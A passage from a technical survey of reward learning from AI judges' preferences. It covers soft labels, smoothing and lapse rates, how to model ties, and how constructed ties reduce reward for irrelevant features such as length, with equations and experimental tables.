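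The hard-label method was ordinary DPO. Conservative DPO used cross-entropy with the soft labels. The new method, geometric averaging, multiplies the gap by 2p − 1 inside the loss, where p is the probability of the likelier answer:

loss(g) = −log σ((2p − 1)g).

A label of 0.55 gives a factor of 0.1, and a label of 0.95 gives 0.9. At a gap of zero, the geometric-averaging loss has the same slope as soft-label cross-entropy, 0.5 − p, where p is the label. As the gap grows, cross-entropy stops widening it at logit(p), whereas geometric averaging keeps widening it without limit for any p above 0.5 and uses the probability only to weight the pair.

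PaLM 2-L then compared each policy's outputs with outputs of its own. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, holding helpful and harmless conversations, and planning everyday activities. Two other versions of the planning data had fewer confident labels.

| Task | Hard labels | Soft-label cross-entropy | Geometric averaging |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Summaries | 16.9% | 17.2% | 19.3% |
| Helpful conversations | 86.2% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
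| Harmless conversations | 75.4% | 75.0% | 77.7% |
| Plans | 83.2% | 76.0% | 85.5% |
| Plans, labels of 0.8 and above removed | 84.8% | 68.6% | 86.9% |
| Plans, mostly lower-confidence labels | 82.8% | 73.2% | 84.3% |

Policies trained with soft-label cross-entropy won less often than those trained with hard labels on five of the six tasks, and they fell furthest behind where most labels were moderate. But the soft-label policies predicted the judge's preferences best on average across three sets of plans. The hard-label policy's accuracy fell from 94% on pairs like its training data to 62% on pairs containing GPT-4 plans and 66% on pairs containing GPT-3.5 plans.

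The researchers attribute this split to a mismatch between predicting preferences and generating text. At test time, the policy always chose its most likely next token. A policy that matches moderate preferences may stay so close to the training data that its most likely output is still mediocre. Larger preference gaps move the policy further from the reference policy.

That explanation is plausible, but the test also favoured large gaps. PaLM 2-L supplied both the labels and the final verdicts, so a policy would not have been marked down for exploiting that model's biases. The penalty also matters, because a weaker one might have let the soft-label policy move further too. On the planning task, geometric averaging worked best with a coefficient of 0.3, compared with 0.1 for ordinary DPO. Since all three methods skip the separate reward model, the results are only weak evidence of how an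 explicit reward model would behave under PPO.

These experiments are now history: they date from 2024 and used models that have long been superseded. Two later works took related ideas in other directions and didn't repeat the comparison between soft and hard labels. Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, asked which of two preferences was stronger, then used the weaker one's gap as a margin m for the stronger:

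loss(g) = −log σ(g − m).

A soft label limits the gap between rewards on weak preferences, whereas a margin pushes the rewards further apart on strong ones. The margin doesn't set a finite target for the gap, and unlimited margins made training unstable until Chittepu and colleagues clipped them to a fixed range. In their experiments with Llama models, improving accuracy on weak preferences at the expense of strong ones could reduce the quality of the policy's replies. This agrees with the PaLM 2 result that the best predictor of preferences need not produce the best text, although the methods differ.

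*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) limits the reward itself by giving each reply a probability distribution over a finite set of ratings. Training raises the probability that the chosen reply has the higher rating. Hard labels still push chosen replies towards the top rating and rejected ones towards the bottom, but the expected gap can't exceed the length of the scale. The drawback is that two excellent replies may both end up near the top.

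### Smoothing, clamping and lapse rates

An engineer with only hard labels can still keep the target reward gap for each pair finite by using label smoothing, which replaces 1 with 1 − α and 0 with α. With α = 0.1, every winner gets a label of 0.9 and a target gap of 2.2, whether the choice was easy or hard for the judge.

In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) use "soft labels" to mean smoothed labels, which don't incorporate a judge's probabilities. They fitted ten reward models to Anthropic's conversation data, changing only the order of training, and measured preference strength as the average difference in reward between the chosen and rejected replies. The average was negative for about a quarter of the pairs, a sign that many of those labels were wrong. In a validation set, GPT-4 agreed with the original label on 96% of the 500 pairs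 with the highest averages, but on only 16% of the 500 with the lowest.

The effect of label smoothing depended on the pairs. When the researchers trained only on the tenth of pairs with the strongest preferences, training loss with hard labels quickly fell to nearly zero while validation loss rose. Smoothing slowed the fall in training loss and clearly improved accuracy. It also reduced the damage from the tenth of pairs most likely to have wrong labels, but had almost no effect on ambiguous pairs.

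Wang, Zheng and colleagues also trained policies with PPO, removing the KL penalty to expose differences between the reward models. With the ordinary reward model, the policy's distance from the reference rose rapidly and erratically late in training. With smoothing on the suspect pairs and a margin on all pairs, it rose steadily. GPT-4 judged the resulting policy much better on harmful prompts, with a smaller improvement on helpful ones. Because smoothing and the margin were used together, these improvements can't be attributed to smoothing alone.

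Smoothing limits the target probability for each pair, but reward gaps can still add up across pairs. Suppose a judge compares eleven outputs only with their neighbours in a ranking, and every label gives the higher-ranked output a 0.9 probability of being preferred. The best fit puts a reward gap of 2.2 between each output and the next, so the first and last differ by 22. Bradley–Terry then gives the last output about a 3 in 10 billion chance of beating the first, although the judge never compared them.

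Direct comparisons between distant outputs reduce this effect. With three outputs and labels of 0.9 for the two neighbouring pairs, the reward gap between the first and third outputs is 4.4. If the judge also compares those two outputs directly, and that label is 0.9 too, the gap falls to 3.3. Adding such pairs to the data can therefore limit the highest rewards more directly than increasing α.

Clamping moves any label outside a chosen range to the nearest limit. Anthropic's Constitutional AI work used it because judges that reasoned before answering gave probabilities close to 0 or 1. Restricting these to between 0.4 and 0.6 gave better results than a range of 0.2 to 0.8. The narrower range limits the target reward gap for each pair to 0.41 and erases most differences in confidence, which does little harm if those differences were unreliable. Gaps can still add up along a chain of comparisons,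 so if A is preferred to B and B to C, the rewards for A and C can differ by more than 0.41.

A lapse rate changes the reward model's predicted probability instead of the label. If the judge answers at random in a share α of cases, the probability that it picks the first output is

p = α/2 + (1 − α)σ(g).

With α = 0.1, p stays between 0.05 and 0.95 however large the gap. This makes the fit less sensitive to occasional absurd verdicts. Suppose the reward model scores a reply 4.6 below its rival, but the judge picked it. The ordinary loss pushes against the gap with a slope of 0.99, whereas the lapse-rate loss pushes with a slope of 0.15, because under that loss the verdict is probably a lapse.

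Solving for the gap gives

g = logit((p − α/2) / (1 − α)).

This formula increases the reward gap that a confident soft label implies. A label of 0.9 now implies a gap of 2.8 instead of 2.2, and a label of 0.95 implies an unlimited gap, because 0.95 is the highest probability the model can produce. Labels above 0.95 also push the gap up without limit, as a hard label does, because the model can't match them.

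The table compares the target gaps under each method. Smoothing soft labels by 0.1 means assuming that one verdict in ten is reversed, which turns a probability p into 0.1 + 0.8p.

| Judge's label | No adjustment | Smoothing by 0.1 | Clamping to 0.4–0.6 | Lapse rate of 0.1 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 1.52 | 0.41 | 2.83 |
| 0.95 | 2.94 | 1.82 | 0.41 | Unlimited |
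| 0.99 | 4.60 | 2.11 | 0.41 | Unlimited |
| 1 (hard) | Unlimited | 2.20 | 0.41 | Unlimited |

A lapse rate suits hard labels from a judge that sometimes answers at random, for example because it loses track of a long conversation. Even then, the gaps between rewards need a separate limit, such as a penalty on large rewards. A lapse rate is the wrong correction for an overconfident judge's soft labels because it widens gaps that are already too large. The slope correction from the previous section shrinks them.

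## How should a "no preference" answer enter the fit?

The Bradley–Terry model cannot represent ties, because the two outputs' chances of winning always add up to 1. An engineer whose judge answers "no preference" can discard the pair, turn the answer into an ordinary label, or switch to a model with a third outcome. This choice also changes the reward gap inferred from wins, because a judge may tie on one pair and pick a winner on another with the same true gap.

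### Why a judge declines to choose

If two replies give the same correct sum in different words, equal rewards are right. Equal rewards are also nearly right when the judge can't see the difference, as when one robot arm stops four millimetres from a button and another stops five.

Other ties don't support equal rewards. One essay may be accurate but dull, while another is lively but wrong about a date, and the judge may have no way to weigh accuracy against style. An engineer can distinguish such a pair from an equal one by correcting a visible flaw in the dull essay and asking again. If the essays were equally good, the improved one should now win. If the judge still can't decide, the two were probably incomparable.

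A judge may also decline to choose because it lacks information. For example, it may be unable to check two long proofs, only one of which is valid. Or it may refuse to compare the replies at all. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024) report in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* that their two judges, Llama 3 70B and Qwen2 72B, occasionally refused to evaluate offensive content. If one reply helps with a crime and the other politely declines, recording the judge's refusal as a tie pulls the two rewards together when they should be far apart.

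Many systems merge these reasons into one code. *RL-VLM-F* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024), which trains simulated robots on a vision-language model's comparisons of images, defines −1 as "incomparable or equally preferable". The judge in *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control* (2026) outputs 0 when it is not confident. In *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* (2024), the third answer means that two observations are equivalent. Separate codes for "equally good" and "cannot tell" would remove the ambiguity. A verdict that flips with the order of the outputs also needs its own code, since position bias may have caused it.

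The share of ties also depends heavily on the judge. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* that people declared draws in roughly 30% to 40% of comparisons in three Chatbot Arena datasets. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), GPT-4.1 declared ties on only 4.25% of single-turn queries, including those where both replies were poor. Liu, Ge and Zhu asked their judges whether the two replies in each pair of Anthropic's conversation data were equally good. Out of more than 160,000 pairs, Llama answered yes for 847 (about 0.5%) and Qwen for 3,553 (about 2.2%). A judge's choice of a winner is therefore weak evidence that it detected a real difference.

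### Four treatments

The simplest treatment is to discard tied pairs before the fit. Half credit keeps them with a label of 0.5. Random assignment picks a winner for each tied pair by coin toss. A tie model treats a tie as a third outcome and fits its probability along with the rewards.

Half credit and random winners have the same expected loss. At a reward gap of g, the average loss over the two results of the coin toss is

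½[−log σ(g)] + ½[−log σ(−g)],

which is also the cross-entropy loss for a label of 0.5. This is a special case of the result that Liu and colleagues proved for all unbiased labels. Half credit is still the better choice, because the coin toss adds noise that a large reward model can memorise.

The equality depends on the loss. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) describes an alternative for noisy labels, the mean absolute error |y − σ(g)|. With a random winner, its average is

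½(1 − σ(g)) + ½σ(g) = ½

at every gap, so the tied pairs have no systematic effect and the engineer might as well discard them. A label of 0.5 still pulls the gap to zero under this loss.

*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) notes that human preference datasets rarely allow indifference, so annotators have to break ties themselves. Liu, Ge and Zhu assume that they do so at random, but a judge might choose the longer reply in 80% of ties, which would give equally good replies a target gap of 1.39. This is one reason engineers sometimes add artificial ties to the data.

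### What working systems do

Agent-training systems that compare images often discard ties. Wang, Sun and colleagues had their judge describe and compare two images, then answer 0, 1, or −1 for no preference, and they left the −1 pairs out of the fit. The resulting policies matched or beat policies trained on the true preferences in six of seven tasks. Discarding ties did no obvious harm, though the result doesn't show how half credit would have performed. *Real-World Offline Reinforcement Learning from Vision Language Model Feedback* (2024) uses the same procedure to label a stored dataset. The traffic-control system also excludes pairs on which its judge was not confident, to make the fit more robust.

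A prompt can include a question about whether two outputs differ before the question of which is better. In *Online Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-augmented Feedback from Large Language Model* (2024), the judge receives the coordinates of a robot arm and a button over two attempts. The first question in the prompt is whether the attempts differ in terms of achieving the goal. This wording excludes differences in the arm's path that are irrelevant to the task.

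Klissarov and colleagues, who gave ties half credit in NetHack, reasoned that letting an uncertain judge decline to choose would reduce the noise from mistaken labels. They kept unreadable answers separate from ties. If their program found no verdict, they asked again, and they dropped the pair if the second attempt also failed. They also automatically labelled identical messages as ties, but these labels had no effect on the fit. Their reward model reads only the message, so it gives identical messages the same reward whatever its parameters, and its prediction already matches the label of 0.5.

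The code −1 distorts the fit if it reaches an ordinary loss function. The slope of the cross-entropy loss is σ(g) − y, so y = −1 gives a slope between 1 and 2 at every reward gap g. One output's reward would then fall without limit, faster than under any real verdict. A program has to remove these pairs, or change their label to 0.5, before the fit.

Developers of chat models also discard ties. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, quote the developers of Llama 3, who kept only pairs in which the chosen reply was better or significantly better. *Beyond Pairs* (2026) offers a variation for prompts with several ranked replies. It puts tied or incomparable replies in the same layer of a graph. The loss compares only replies in different layers, so tied replies don't directly affect each other's rewards, but comparisons with better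 and worse replies still affect both.

### Two models of a tie

The Rao–Kupper model, from 1967, assumes that a judge has a threshold of perception. The judge sees the true gap plus some random noise and declares a tie if the result is too small. With a threshold of log θ, where θ is at least 1, the probabilities are

P(1 wins) = σ(g − log θ),

P(2 wins) = σ(−g − log θ),

P(tie) = (θ² − 1) · P(1 wins) · P(2 wins).

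Setting θ = 1 removes ties and restores Bradley–Terry. With θ = 3, equally good outputs tie half the time and each wins a quarter of the time.

Davidson's model, from 1970, starts from a different requirement. Among pairs with a winner, the odds should depend only on the two outputs' strengths, so that P(1 wins) / P(2 wins) = e^g, as in Bradley–Terry. The probability of a tie is proportional to the geometric mean of the two winning probabilities. Write S for e^(g/2) + e^(−g/2) + ν, where ν is at least 0. Then

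P(1 wins) = e^(g/2) / S,

P(2 wins) = e^(−g/2) / S,

P(tie) = ν / S.

This is the form in *Probabilistic Models over Ordered Partitions with Application in Learning to Rank* (2010), with the numerator and denominator divided by a common factor. Chen and colleagues write 2ν where this formula has ν, so their ν = 1 corresponds to ν = 2 here.

The Rao–Kupper and Davidson models can predict the same tie rate for equally good outputs but different rates for unequal ones. With θ = 3 and ν = 2, both predict that equally good outputs tie half the time. At a gap of 3, Rao–Kupper predicts ties in 11% of comparisons and Davidson in 30%. At a gap of 6, they predict 0.7% and 9%, respectively.

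### How half credit and discarding change the gap

Suppose that the judge follows the Rao–Kupper model but the engineer fits Bradley–Terry. Write x for e^g, so that P(1 wins) = x / (x + θ) and P(2 wins) = 1 / (1 + θx). With half credit, the average label for the first output is P(1 wins) + ½P(tie). The three probabilities sum to 1, so this average equals ½[1 + P(1 wins) − P(2 wins)]. Dividing it by the corresponding average for the second output gives the odds

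x · (2θx + 1 + θ²) / ((1 + θ²)x + 2θ).

The fitted gap is the logarithm of these odds:

fitted gap = g + log[(2θx + 1 + θ²) / ((1 + θ²)x + 2θ)].

This is the bias theorem of Liu, Ge and Zhu. For a positive gap the fraction is below 1, so half credit shrinks the gap. With θ = 3 and a true gap of 1, the fraction is 0.79 and the fitted gap is 0.77. As the true gap grows, the fraction approaches 2θ / (1 + θ²), which is 0.6 when θ = 3, so the fitted gap is too small by at most log(1 / 0.6) = 0.51.

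Discarding ties errs in the opposite direction. The remaining verdicts have odds of

P(1 wins) / P(2 wins) = x · (1 + θx) / (x + θ),

so the fitted gap is g + log[(1 + θx) / (x + θ)]. With θ = 3, a true gap of 1 becomes 1.47. The excess approaches log θ, or 1.10, as the gap grows. Discarding inflates the gap because the threshold turns many of the weaker output's occasional wins into ties, which makes the surviving verdicts look more one-sided than the outputs deserve.

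Under Davidson's model, discarding ties leaves the gap unbiased, because the odds among the remaining verdicts are exactly e^g. Half credit gives odds of

(e^(g/2) + ν/2) / (e^(−g/2) + ν/2).

When the true gap g is large, the denominator of this fraction is close to ν/2, so the fitted gap is close to g/2 + log(2/ν) and grows only half as fast as g. With ν = 1, a true gap of 6 gives a fitted gap of 3.6.

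Ties may also be unrelated to the gap, for example if the judge refuses to discuss certain topics. If a constant share c of comparisons are ties, discarding them again gives an unbiased estimate. Half credit gives an average label of c/2 + (1 − c)σ(g), which is the previous section's formula for a lapse rate. The fitted gap then can't exceed log((2 − c)/c), however much better one output is.

The table gives the fitted gap under each pattern, assuming unlimited data:

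| True gap | Rao–Kupper (θ = 3), half credit | Rao–Kupper, discard | Davidson (ν = 1), half credit | Davidson, discard | Constant 35% ties, half credit | Constant 35% ties, discard |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.77 | 1.47 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 2.54 | 3.98 | 1.93 | 3.00 | 1.35 | 3.00 |
| 6 | 5.49 | 7.09 | 3.62 | 6.00 | 1.54 | 6.00 |

The limits of 0.51 and 1.10 under Rao–Kupper apply to pairs that the judge compares directly. Suppose eleven outputs lie 1 apart on the true scale and the judge compares only neighbours. The first and last differ by 10, but the fit puts them 7.7 apart if ties get half credit and 14.7 apart if ties are discarded. If the penalty weight τ is 1, a gap of 14.7 makes the ratio of the best output's probability to the worst's under the optimised policy about 110 times what the true gap would give. Extreme outputs often get their rewards through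 such chains, so small errors on typical pairs can add up to large ones at the top.

Shrinking every gap by the same factor would be harmless, since the engineer could lower τ to compensate. Half credit does this under Davidson's model with ν = 2, where it halves every gap. But no choice of τ can undo the compression in the last half-credit column, where true gaps of 3 and 6 become nearly equal.

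### Checking which pattern the data follow

The right treatment of ties depends on how quickly they become rarer as the quality gap between the two outputs grows. Measuring this requires an estimate of quality that doesn't come from the fit under test, such as several human votes per pair, the score from an automatic check or a robot's true progress. An engineer can then group the pairs by the difference in this estimate and record how often the better output wins, loses and ties in each group.

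To compare the two formulas for P(tie), the engineer can then plot the logarithm of each bin's tie share against the logarithm of its (win share × loss share). Rao–Kupper predicts a line with a slope of 1, and Davidson predicts a slope of ½. A flat line means that ties are unrelated to the gap. The bins at large gaps matter most but contain few losses. Under Rao–Kupper with θ = 3, the worse output wins only about 16 of 1,000 comparisons at a gap of 3. Wide bins can also distort the slope by mixing pairs with different gaps. If the slope falls between ½ and 1, the engineer can fit both models and compare their predictions on held-out verdicts.

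Wang, Sun and colleagues made a similar check on their robot tasks. They divided image pairs into ten bins by the difference in true progress and counted the correct, incorrect and "no preference" answers in each bin. The share of "no preference" answers generally fell as the difference grew, most clearly for balancing a pole, opening a drawer and pushing a football. This supports treating many of those answers as signs of small differences, but a downward trend alone is consistent with both tie models.

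In the Chatbot Arena data, by contrast, Tang and colleagues found that draws were about equally common whether two chat models had similar or very different ratings. Among the tenth of comparisons with the largest rating differences, draws were only 4% to 11% less likely than elsewhere. The question mattered more. In 3,000 comparisons that GPT-4.1 rated for difficulty and objectivity, draws were 37% more likely on the easiest questions and 35% more likely on the most objective ones.

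Ignoring draws when updating the models' ratings improved predictions of later results, which still included draws. The relative gain averaged 1.1% for Bradley–Terry and 3.0% for Elo. Leaving out the same number of comparisons at random did not help, so the gain did not come from using less data.

This result does not mean that a reward model should ignore ties, because Arena rates chat models, whereas a reward model scores individual replies. A strong model and a weak one may both answer an easy question correctly. The tie is then weak evidence about the models' relative ability but good evidence that the two replies deserve equal rewards.

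### Do ties improve the trained model?

Chen and colleagues added ties to DPO. For translation, they sampled 32 translations of each sentence and scored them with BLEURT, an automatic quality metric. They paired the best with the worst as a clear preference and the two with the closest scores as a tie. They also trained a summarisation model, for which about 15% of the pairs counted as ties.

Training ordinary DPO on the tied pairs, with the marginally better output as the winner, lowered quality but kept the policy closer to the reference policy. The two tie models achieved about the same quality as DPO trained only on clear pairs, while staying closer to the reference.

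The effect on the gaps was much larger. The table shows the mean and standard deviation of the reward gap on unseen Chinese–English translation pairs, measured from the better output to the worse one, with a penalty weight of 0.1:

| Training | Clear pairs | Tied pairs |
|---|---:|---:|
| DPO, ties discarded | 8.2 ± 12.0 | 0.7 ± 13.2 |
| DPO, slightly better output wins | 2.4 ± 3.3 | 0.4 ± 4.8 |
| Rao–Kupper | 2.9 ± 4.3 | 0.0 ± 1.3 |
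| Davidson | 4.6 ± 5.8 | 0.0 ± 2.0 |

When trained without ties, the model often assigned rewards more than 10 apart to nearly equal translations, and which translation got the higher reward was close to arbitrary. The average difference was only 0.7 because positive and negative differences largely cancelled. Discarding ties, though unbiased, can therefore still produce bad rewards when data are limited, because it removes the examples that would have kept the rewards for similar outputs close together. The ties in this experiment came from an automatic score, so they all represent small differences rather than refusals or missing information. The experiment also had no run with ties labelled 0.5.

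Liu, Ge and Zhu tested the Rao–Kupper model on ties from language-model judges. They trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, on mixtures with different shares of tied pairs, using either their tie model or ordinary DPO. Either Llama or Qwen labelled the ties, and the other compared the trained models' replies. The tie model's win rate rose with the share of ties. When Llama labelled and Qwen compared, the tie model won more than half the time whenever ties made up over 20% of the data. It did slightly worse with the roles reversed, perhaps because Qwen had labelled too many pairs as ties.

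The tie model's clearest win over ordinary DPO came when every training pair was a tie. But a tie model trained only on ties can learn only to keep every reward gap at zero, which in DPO means leaving the policy unchanged. Ordinary DPO needs a winner for every pair, so it was fitting choices that were mostly noise. The result shows that training on noise is worse than not training at all, and discarding the ties might have worked just as well.

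They set θ to 5 because that value had done best in an earlier test of a correction for forced choices, where it raised a very small model's accuracy from 53.3% to 60.4%. The correction is puzzling. Forced choices already reflect a shrunken gap, so the loss should shrink the model's gap before comparing it with them. The published procedure instead subtracts the negative bias, which enlarges the model's gap and would make the fitted reward shrink a second time. With θ = 3, a true gap of 1 would end up at 0.58. The accuracy gain may therefore have another cause.

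A value of 5 also fits the judges' behaviour poorly, since it implies that equally good replies tie two times in three. Liu, Ge and Zhu cite earlier reward models in which the reward gap was between −0.6 and 2.94 for 83.6% of the pairs in the same dataset. Even if half credit had shrunk those gaps, θ = 5 would predict ties on at least 8% of the dataset, whereas the judges reported ties on 0.5% and 2.2%.

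Liu and colleagues, in their study of ordinal feedback, used half credit and varied the share of ties. They kept the training set at 32,768 pairs, so each tie replaced a pair with a winner. The first row gives the runs without ties from the previous section, and the cross-entropy is again against the exact probabilities:

| Share of ties | Llama, cross-entropy | Llama, held-out | Llama, RewardBench | Gemma, cross-entropy | Gemma, held-out | Gemma, RewardBench |
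|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 1.04 | 92.2% | 76.6% | 6.48 | 93.6% | 83.2% |
| 25% | 0.33 | 93.4% | 76.7% | 0.60 | 94.7% | 84.9% |
| 50% | 0.42 | 93.4% | 75.5% | 0.58 | 95.3% | 82.8% |
| 75% | 0.53 | 92.7% | 77.5% | 0.61 | 95.2% | 82.4% |
| 100% | 0.69 | 34.3% | 44.2% | 0.69 | 48.1% | 49.3% |

Replacing a quarter of the choices with ties improved held-out accuracy by just over a point for both models. On RewardBench, it added 1.7 points for Gemma and almost nothing for Llama, and larger shares of ties had no consistent effect. Cross-entropy changed much more, falling by about two-thirds for Llama and nine-tenths for Gemma. Ties barely changed the rankings but stopped the reward gaps from becoming far too large. When trained only on ties, the models learned to give every output the same reward.

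Liu and colleagues argue against tie models because a reward model needs to capture preferences, not predict ties, and because θ adds a setting to tune. Their objection is fair for ranking, since half credit preserves the order of the outputs under all three patterns of ties. But optimisation also depends on the size of the gaps, and half credit can compress the largest ones severely. Engineers also don't have to tune θ by hand. *Probabilistic Models over Ordered Partitions with Application in Learning to Rank* writes θ as 1 + e^α, which keeps it above 1 for any α, and fits α to the data along with the rest of the model.

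## Can ties stop a reward model from rewarding irrelevant features?

Engineers can create ties without a judge by pairing an output with a copy that differs only in something that shouldn't matter, such as length or decoration. In small, controlled experiments, training on such pairs greatly reduced the reward for those features. There is much less evidence from natural preference data.

### How a fit learns to reward length

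Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) point out in *RRM* that if the longer reply wins in 80% of the training pairs, a reward model can rank 80% of them correctly just by counting tokens. Longer replies can win this often even if the judge doesn't favour length, because careful replies may tend to be longer.

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, calculated how much weight such a feature receives. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features, some relevant to quality and some not. With one of each, the reward gap between winner and loser is

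g = w_c · Δc + w_s · Δs,

where Δc is the winner's advantage in the relevant feature, say accuracy, and Δs is its advantage in the irrelevant one, say length.

Length can gain weight by two routes. One is a mean difference: if winners are longer on average, the first training step already raises w_s. The other is correlation: if accuracy and length tend to differ together, a change in one weight alters the best value of the other. When the gaps are small, the fit settles at

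w_s = 2 · (C_cc · M_s − C_cs · M_c) / (C_cc · C_ss − C_cs²).

M_c and M_s are the average differences, and each C is the average of a product, so C_cs is the average of Δc · Δs. Suppose that C_cc and C_ss are 1, C_cs is 0.5 and M_c is 0.2. The weights then depend on how much longer the winners are:

| Winners' average length advantage, M_s | Weight on accuracy | Weight on length |
|---:|---:|---:|
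| 0 | 0.53 | −0.27 |
| 0.1 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.27 | 0.27 |

The paper proves that either route "generically" produces a nonzero weight. The middle row is an exception, where the two routes cancel because winners are longer only by the amount their accuracy predicts. With unlimited data, this happens whenever the judge follows the Bradley–Terry model and the reward model can detect everything behind the judge's choices. Length keeps a weight if it helps predict the winner beyond what the other features predict. This may happen because the judge favours long replies, or because length stands in for quality that the reward model misses. At least one is likely in practice.

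More data from the same source doesn't change the weight, because the formula contains only averages over that source, and extra pairs just make the estimates of those averages more precise. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues trained a small neural network on data with an irrelevant feature, then tested it on pairs where the feature's correlation with quality was reversed. The network ranked only about 25% of these pairs correctly, whether it had trained on 2,000 pairs or 128,000.

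Drawing preference pairs from more language models can help keep a reward model from rewarding irrelevant features. If one model writes all the winners and another all the losers, any consistent stylistic difference between them predicts the label. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) compared such data with pairs drawn from a larger pool of models and labelled by a judge. Reward metrics differed substantially between the two datasets, which the paper attributes to extra signals in the two-model data.

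### The push from a constructed tie

A constructed tie is a pair of outputs that are equal in every relevant feature and different in an irrelevant one, with each output labelled the winner equally often. An engineer can include the pair twice with opposite labels, or toss a coin for each pair. Write m for the reward gap that the model wrongly assigns. The average loss over the two labels is the same as for half credit in the previous section, and its slope with respect to m is

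½[σ(m) − σ(−m)] = ½ tanh(m/2).

Since Δc is zero, m equals w_s · Δs, and the gradient with respect to the weight on length is

½ tanh(m/2) · Δs.

In DPO, the penalty weight multiplies this expression. The gradient for the weight on accuracy is zero, so a perfect tie changes that weight only indirectly, when the other parameters readjust.

| Wrongly assigned gap, m | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
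| Strength of the push, ½ tanh(m/2) | 0 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

The push is zero when the model gives both outputs the same reward, and it levels off at one half as the gap grows, so a gap of 6 gets only about twice the push of a gap of 1. Constructed ties differ from ordinary half credit in the choice of pairs, since many of a judge's own ties are between outputs so alike that m is close to zero.

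*Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, the researchers' own account of the work, compares ties with pairs in which the better reply is deliberately the shorter one. These pairs reduce the reward for length more strongly than ties do, but they keep reducing it past zero, so too many would teach the model to penalise length. To build them, the engineer also has to know which feature to target.

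Ties lower the weight on length, but ordinary pairs still push it up. In the bottom row of the earlier example, the weight on length falls from 0.27 to 0.17 if ties make up 30% of the training set and their length differences are as large as those in ordinary pairs. If the ties' average squared length difference is five times as large, the weight on length falls to 0.07 and the weight on accuracy rises from 0.27 to 0.37. A few ties with large length differences can therefore lower the weight on length more than many ties with small ones.

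### Tie training on hotel recommendations

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues tested the method on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small chat model, which they trained with DPO to recommend one of two invented hotels. Price, distance and rating determined which was better. Building age, lobby size, number of employees and other irrelevant fields correlated with quality during training. The researchers then measured accuracy with that correlation kept, removed or reversed. For the ties, they chose hotels of nearly equal quality and labelled the winner at random:

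| Training data | Correlation kept | Removed | Reversed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary pairs | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| With 30% ties, weak contrast | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| With 30% ties, strong contrast | 92% | 83% | 87% |

The extra data in the runs with ties can't alone explain the gain, because the two kinds of tie came in equal numbers and gave different results. The best run did better with the correlation reversed than with it removed, although a model that ignored the irrelevant fields should do about equally well in both cases. That run's model may have learned a slight preference for older buildings and smaller lobbies, which would help only on the reversed pairs.

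### Choosing which ties to add

If most ties have little effect, an engineer can save computation by training on only the most useful ones. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of finding them. Both start from a model trained only on ordinary pairs.

Selection by influence estimates how much each tie would reduce the model's reliance on the irrelevant features. The estimate multiplies tanh(m/2), which is how strongly the tie pushes the two rewards together, by a measure of whether that push still reduces reliance after the other weights readjust. Some ties increase reliance. The calculation needs a gradient for every tie and an estimate of the loss's curvature.

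Selection by margin takes the ties with the largest gaps, ignoring sign, so it only requires running the model. Moya, Matlia and colleagues proved that, on average, this is the best rule that uses gaps alone. Their proof assumes that the feature differences are normally distributed and vary in the same pattern as in ordinary data, and that the ties carry little total weight. A tie's expected influence is then proportional to m · tanh(m/2), where m is the size of its gap, so a tie with a gap of 3 has about six times the expected influence of a tie with a gap of 1.

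The experiments tested both rules on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, with 5,000 ordinary pairs and a pool of 2,000 ties per task. In a new version of the hotel task, quality included a random component that the text didn't show. The irrelevant fields usually tracked total quality, so they helped predict the winner. Each tie paired a profile with a copy that differed only in seven of these fields. The other task used pairs of safe and unsafe replies, with up to eight blue-diamond emojis inserted in each reply. The safe reply always won and usually had more emojis. Each tie paired a safe reply with a copy that had no emojis.

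The table gives accuracy on pairs where the irrelevant feature carries no information. Reliance is the average squared reward gap on ties held back from training, so zero is ideal.

| Ties added | Hotels, accuracy | Hotels, reliance | Emojis, accuracy | Emojis, reliance |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 73.4% | 27.38 | 71.1% | 20.69 |
| 500 at random | 85.7% | 5.12 | 77.5% | 5.15 |
| 500 by margin | 92.9% | 1.38 | 81.3% | 2.05 |
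| 500 by influence | 93.1% | 1.25 | 79.5% | 3.36 |
| All 2,000 | 95.8% | 0.48 | 84.0% | 0.70 |

Adding random ties removed most of the reward model's reliance on irrelevant features, and selecting which ties to add removed much of the rest. The selection rule that needs less compute matched the more demanding one on hotels and beat it on emojis. With the correlation reversed, accuracy on hotels was 92.1% with 500 ties chosen by margin, 74.6% with random ties and 30.5% with no ties. A run on the larger Qwen3-4B showed similar gains from selection, though with only one random seed.

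Adding all 2,000 ties left accuracy on ordinary pairs unchanged at about 98% for hotels but lowered it from 96.1% to 92.6% for emojis. Some loss is to be expected, because the number of emojis predicted the winner in the ordinary data. An engineer who compares reward models only by their accuracy on ordinary pairs could therefore reject the better one.

These results come from training a fresh model on ordinary pairs and ties together. When the researchers instead continued training the existing hotel model with all 2,000 ties, accuracy on the uninformative pairs rose to 86.9%, but reliance also rose, from 27.38 to 32.75. The model ranked more pairs correctly but still gave equally good hotels very different rewards, and optimisation could exploit those differences. Engineers should measure reward gaps on held-out ties as well as accuracy.

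### Neutral pairs from other prompts

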